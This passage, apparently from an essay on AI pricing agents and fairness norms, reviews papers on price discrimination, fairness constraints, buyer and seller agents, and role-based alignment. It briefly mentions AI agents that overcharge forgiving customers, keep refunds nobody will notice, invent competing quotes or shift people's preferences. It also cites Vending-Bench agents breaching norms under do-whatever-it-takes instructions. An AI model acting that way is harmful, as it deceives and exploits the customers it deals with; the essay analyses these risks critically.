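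If an AI avoids unfair pricing only when it predicts a loss, its restraint also depends on how the company earns its money. *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms* (Su and Li, 2026) models a platform that charges fees to both customers and sellers. Customers who are willing to pay more resent it when others pay less, so a discount for one group reduces sales to the other. The platform also loses a seller's fee on each lost sale. Suppose two platforms have equally offended customers, and on each, charging different prices brings in an extra $100 from customers overall but prevents 20 sales. A platform that earns $3 per sale from sellers loses $60 in fees and keeps the price difference, while one that earns $10 per sale loses $200 and drops it.

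Su and Li think this may explain why Takeaway.com, a food-delivery platform, says it doesn't tailor prices to customers, while Uber Eats price-discriminates more. A few examples chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

Retaliation also protects people in proportion to what they spend. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that even a perfectly competitive market gives little weight to someone who starts with little. If a regular customer spends $100 a year with a shop and a poorer one spends $10, a profit-maximizing system will give one angry regular customer as much weight as ten angry poorer ones.

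Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows when this kind of restraint ends. In the model, a seller's software deals repeatedly with a buyer's software, and an excessive offer damages the relationship only if the buyer can trace it to the seller. A seller that looks only at current profit, or that can come back under a new name, has no reason to protect the relationship. Xie notes that better data can make a seller more accurate at extracting money without making it more restrained. A seller could even predict which customers forgive quickly and overcharge them.

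Someone outside the company could instead make breaches of fairness expensive. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to expect profit-maximizing firms to adopt fairness voluntarily. They simulated health-insurance and credit markets in which a learning system sets a tax on firms' margins. The rate tends to be higher for firms that serve different income groups less evenly. The tax raised the fairness measure by up to 16% compared with an unregulated market.

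A tax of this kind works like giving the norm weight in the objective, but only for breaches the tax authority can detect. Records of who bought insurance would not reveal that someone in a care home was owed a refund and never received it. The simulation also measures social welfare as firms' after-tax profit multiplied by fairness. This measure leaves out what customers gain or lose, so the simulation is weak evidence that they would be better off.

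### Rules that equalize two groups

Much of the technical work on fair pricing uses fixed rules. Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, study a seller who can charge two groups different prices but has to limit the difference between the groups. Let M₀ and M₁ be the thing the rule compares, such as the two prices. An asterisk marks the prices the seller would choose with no rule. The seller then maximizes profit subject to

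|M₀(*p*₀) − M₁(*p*₁)| ≤ (1 − *α*) · |M₀(*p*₀\*) − M₁(*p*₁\*)|

At *α* = 0 the rule has no effect, and at *α* = 1 it requires complete equality.

In the paper's main example, with all amounts multiplied by ten, a product costs the seller $6. Of 100 customers, 35 are in group 0 and value the product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10, while the other 65 are in group 1 and value it at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $45. The table shows what happens when the rule compares prices, with the numbers of buyers given as averages.

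| Required fairness | Price for group 0 | Price for group 1 | Buyers in group 0 | Buyers in group 1 | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*α* = 0) | $8.00 | $25.50 | 7.0 | 28.2 | $563 |
| *α* = 0.1 | $8.51 | $24.26 | 5.2 | 30.0 | $560 |
| *α* = 0.2 | $9.02 | $23.02 | 3.4 | 31.7 | $551 |
| *α* = 0.25 or more | $25.50 | $25.50 | 0 | 28.2 | $549 |

A mild rule makes group 0 pay more and group 1 pay less, and it increases the total gains of buyers and seller. But a regulator who pushes the rule slightly past its best level, to just above *α* = 0.2, gets its worst result. At that point the seller does better by giving up on group 0 and charging everyone $25.50. Prices are equal, but nobody in group 0 buys. Compared with having no rule, the seller and group 0 are worse off, and group 1 pays the same price.

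Besides price, the rule could compare the share of each group that buys, the average gain per person, or how much the people who didn't buy had been willing to pay. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the two groups value the product differently on average, no prices can equalize all four measures. The measures can also conflict. In the example, equalizing prices requires raising the price for group 0, while equalizing the share of buyers requires lowering it. An optimizer therefore can't follow an instruction to treat both groups fairly until somebody chooses a measure.

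Equality between groups is also a different norm from dual entitlement. The formula compares two groups' prices at the same time, whereas dual entitlement compares today's price and profit with the usual ones. A store that charges everyone $20 for a shovel after a storm satisfies the formula at *α* = 1, but most of the Canadians surveyed called that price unfair. A shop that refused every refund would also treat its customers equally. Dutch respondents liked student discounts, even though these break the rule of equal prices.

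Designers also have to decide where to put the fairness constraint. Pricing software typically estimates how demand responds to price, then chooses the most profitable prices. Elmachtoub and colleagues examine what happens when designers impose fairness on the estimates. They start with a common approach in machine learning, which is to make prediction errors equally large for both groups.

In their model, the system can't reduce the larger error any further, so it increases the smaller one. It can overestimate how sensitive the better-understood group is to price and so charge that group less, or underestimate its sensitivity and charge more. When the constraint is mild, both solutions satisfy it equally well, and standard software may return either. If it picks one at random, consumers lose on average. An owner who asked only for equally accurate predictions could get a less fair price.

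Constraining prices or access directly is safer, but the effects depend on whether fairness is imposed when estimating demand or when setting prices. Designers can distort the demand estimates just enough that a pricing team interested only in profit chooses fairer prices. When the groups are similar in size and have paid similar prices in the past, a small amount of price fairness helps consumers more if it is imposed this way than if it is imposed at the pricing stage. Equal access, by contrast, helps consumers more when imposed at the pricing stage. In a case study of a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, with customers grouped by income, this was better for both the seller and consumers.

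Distorting the estimates leaves the pricing team with a demand model that its designers know to be wrong. Anyone who later wants to change the level of fairness has to retrain the model.

A price cap can raise profit if it corrects a mistaken estimate. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the system would charge a group about 2.16 when the most profitable price is 2.00. A cap between the two earns the seller more and saves the customers money. This benefit of fairness comes from correcting the error and is unrelated to retaliation, so it would disappear if the system's estimates improved.

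### Proof that the seller kept its promise

A constraint is little use to a customer who can't tell whether the seller follows it. That problem may become easier to solve as buyers start to use their own software. In Xie's model, a pricing agent commits to leaving the buyer a certain share of a product's value, and a buying agent rejects any offer that leaves its owner less than a certain share.

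Good intentions aren't enough for a deal. Suppose both owners think the buyer should keep 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates that a fan is worth $60 to the buyer and asks for $48. The buyer's agent estimates $55 and will pay at most $44. There is no sale, although both agents followed the same fairness rule. If *m*_S and *m*_B are the two estimates, *η* is the share the seller promises and *σ* is the share the buyer requires, a sale needs

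(1 − *η*) · *m*_S ≤ (1 − *σ*) · *m*_B

Evidence from the seller can help, but different kinds show different things. If the seller proves that its data pointed to $60, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate and accept a higher price. Proof that the software ran the promised rule shows that the seller didn't secretly charge more than the rule allows. The housebound customer would benefit most from proof of which data went into the price, because it could show whether the seller used her difficulty in leaving home.

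Reliable proof of restraint could make both sides less defensive. In one of Xie's calculations, a seller that can't prove restraint keeps its freedom to charge high prices, and the buyer's agent demands 25% of the value. When the seller can prove restraint, it commits to lower prices and the buyer's agent demands only 5%. The seller's payoff rises by 29% before the cost of the proof, because more sales go through. This is a theoretical example with chosen numbers, so it shows only that this outcome is possible.

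Sellers have too little incentive to provide proof when much of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer need to investigate each offer, and too much when the proof mainly helps sellers justify a high price. Nor can any proof establish that 20% was the right share to promise. If a hardware store proved that its software charged exactly what the market would bear after a storm, its customers would be just as angry.

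Buying agents might help more with the refund, since an agent that keeps receipts and has permission to act could claim the $40 for the woman in the care home. But a seller could then learn which customers have no agent and keep the refunds owed to them instead. An objective that gives weight to unseen breaches would protect those customers too.

### Following a role instead of adding up preferences

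A system that gives weight to a norm has to get that norm from somewhere. One traditional proposal is for AI to maximize the sum of everyone's preference satisfaction, with a fixed weight for each person. The $48 fan is a problem for this proposal. The customer loses $8 and the owner gains $8, so with equal weights and satisfaction measured in dollars, the total doesn't change. Her dislike of unequal treatment might lower the total, but she doesn't know the price is unequal.

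Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject this approach for broader reasons in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. People often can't rank their own options, and comparing one person's gain with another's takes moral judgment as well as arithmetic. A single system could hardly compute the best outcome for everyone, and no company has the incentive to build one that serves all people impartially.

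One proposal is that an AI should follow the standards of its role, as a doctor or teacher is expected to. A general assistant would not presume to know what its user values, and it would respect the interests of others. It might refuse a request to directly harm somebody, for example. When several people have a stake in a system, they would negotiate its standards. A self-driving car would then follow the rules of the road instead of calculating everybody's preferences at each junction.

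Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some current training already works this way, although its developers describe it as learning preferences. The people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so they are applying a standard rather than reporting which answer they personally like. A developer could similarly ask people whether an agent behaved as a good shopkeeper should.

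Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also reject the search for one objective that everybody shares. In their view, societies hold together despite deep disagreement because they have norms and institutions for settling conflicts. They call conduct normative if a widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the alternative.

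A designer could apply this definition to each case separately or to the general kind of conduct. If a shop keeps the refund owed to the woman in the care home, nobody will disapprove, because nobody will know, but people do disapprove of that kind of conduct when they hear about it. A system that predicts disapproval in each case therefore keeps the money, while one that follows the general pattern pays her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's proposal to predict what a community would condemn needs the same clarification. It protects her only if the prediction is about a community that knows what happened.

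Leibo and colleagues are optimistic that language models can handle unwritten norms, since a user can tell a model to behave as a human janitor would. The Vending-Bench results suggest that knowing the norms isn't enough when an agent is told to do whatever it takes. In the simulated repair market, though, one sentence about fairness made fraud rare, so assigning a role like the janitor's may work if the other instructions don't override it.

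The choice of role also matters. Many people expect a salesperson to bluff, so an agent that imitated one might invent a competing quote. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the ideal of a good assistant. Aiming for that ideal avoids copying common bad habits, but someone still has to define it.

Another objection is that buyers and sellers may never agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the terms people would have agreed to, much as a court supplies an implied term in a contract. Where a system hardly affects others, people can also disagree and each use their own standards. Agreement matters most when one person's system can leave someone else much worse off. Pricing systems often can, and because buyers and sellers have opposite interests in the price, the terms of a hypothetical agreement may depend heavily on who works them out.

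### Norms that may not deserve obedience

The norms discussed so far all protect somebody the shop could exploit, but other norms are unjust. Leibo and colleagues give the example of slavery, which societies once accepted as appropriate. They also cite Babcock and colleagues (2017), who found that women were more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to accept. If an AI manager learned from such an office whom to ask, it would keep giving those tasks to women.

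A system that predicts retaliation treats prejudice the same way as a complaint about unfairness. Suppose a shop hires a cashier from a minority group, and 25 prejudiced customers, each worth $100 a year to the shop, threaten to leave. The system would predict a loss of $2,500 a year, the same as if 25 customers left over an unfair price, and would remove the cashier if that cost less. A system with a weight on norms has the same problem if its designer measured V by polling those customers.

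One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a rule can be justified to each person it affects on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, a standard that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The cashier can reasonably reject a rule under which she loses a job because of who she is, but a shop can't reasonably reject a rule that it pay refunds it has promised. The standard won't convince everyone, since people disagree about what is reasonable, but it at least requires a designer to consider the person a norm burdens and not just the people who complain.

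Inefficient norms are harder to judge. If the hardware store keeps its shovels at $15, they may go to whoever arrives first, while someone who urgently needs one goes without. This objection is stronger for taxis, because there is evidence that surge pricing attracts drivers. But a store can often respect the norm and reduce the harm it causes. It could limit each customer to one shovel, or order more and charge extra only for the delivery. A system that can only set prices can't do either, so giving it more actions to choose from may help more than giving it a better objective.

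When people disagree about a norm, the size and direction of the disagreement matter. Nearly everyone objects to using personal data to raise a price, but people are divided over a discount for a poorer customer. Some want equal prices, while others want her to be able to afford the product. Giving V a single average value would hide that division. It would be more honest for the system to treat the question as open and refer the policy to people.

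Norms also change, and a pricing system can help change them, as the Zurich experiments suggest. Even a system with a weight on V could raise its prices gradually until customers thought them normal, and then record no breach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a related problem, that an AI might shift people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and concede that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate from illegitimate influence. A partial remedy is to judge prices by the expectations of people who haven't dealt with the system.

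### Who chooses the norm

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen to argue that a coherent measure of social welfare can't come only from individuals' assessments of their own well-being. No formula can choose for everyone which values to pursue, so people have to decide together, and their decision will conflict with some people's values.

Leibo and colleagues would let each community customize its AI, so that a comedy writer and a kindergarten could have different standards. This suits a tool whose users share a purpose. But in a shop, the owner configures the agent and the customers have to accept the result, so the choice would mostly be the owner's.

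A majority of customers might have voted for the personalized prices in the recruitment company's experiment, because most of them gained even though customers as a whole lost. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving extra influence, and sometimes a veto, to the people with the most to lose. Housebound customers would then have more say over personalized prices than shoppers who can easily go elsewhere.

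Different people could reasonably decide different questions. Legislatures are best placed to settle contested rules that affect whole markets, such as whether shops may personalize food prices. Owners can decide whether to give up $500 to keep shovels at $15, since they bear that cost. Norms that almost nobody disputes, such as paying refunds and not inventing quotes, could be built into the agent so that an owner's instruction to maximize profit doesn't override them. The companies that build agents would have to do this, but they sell to shops, and a shop may prefer an agent that keeps the $40.
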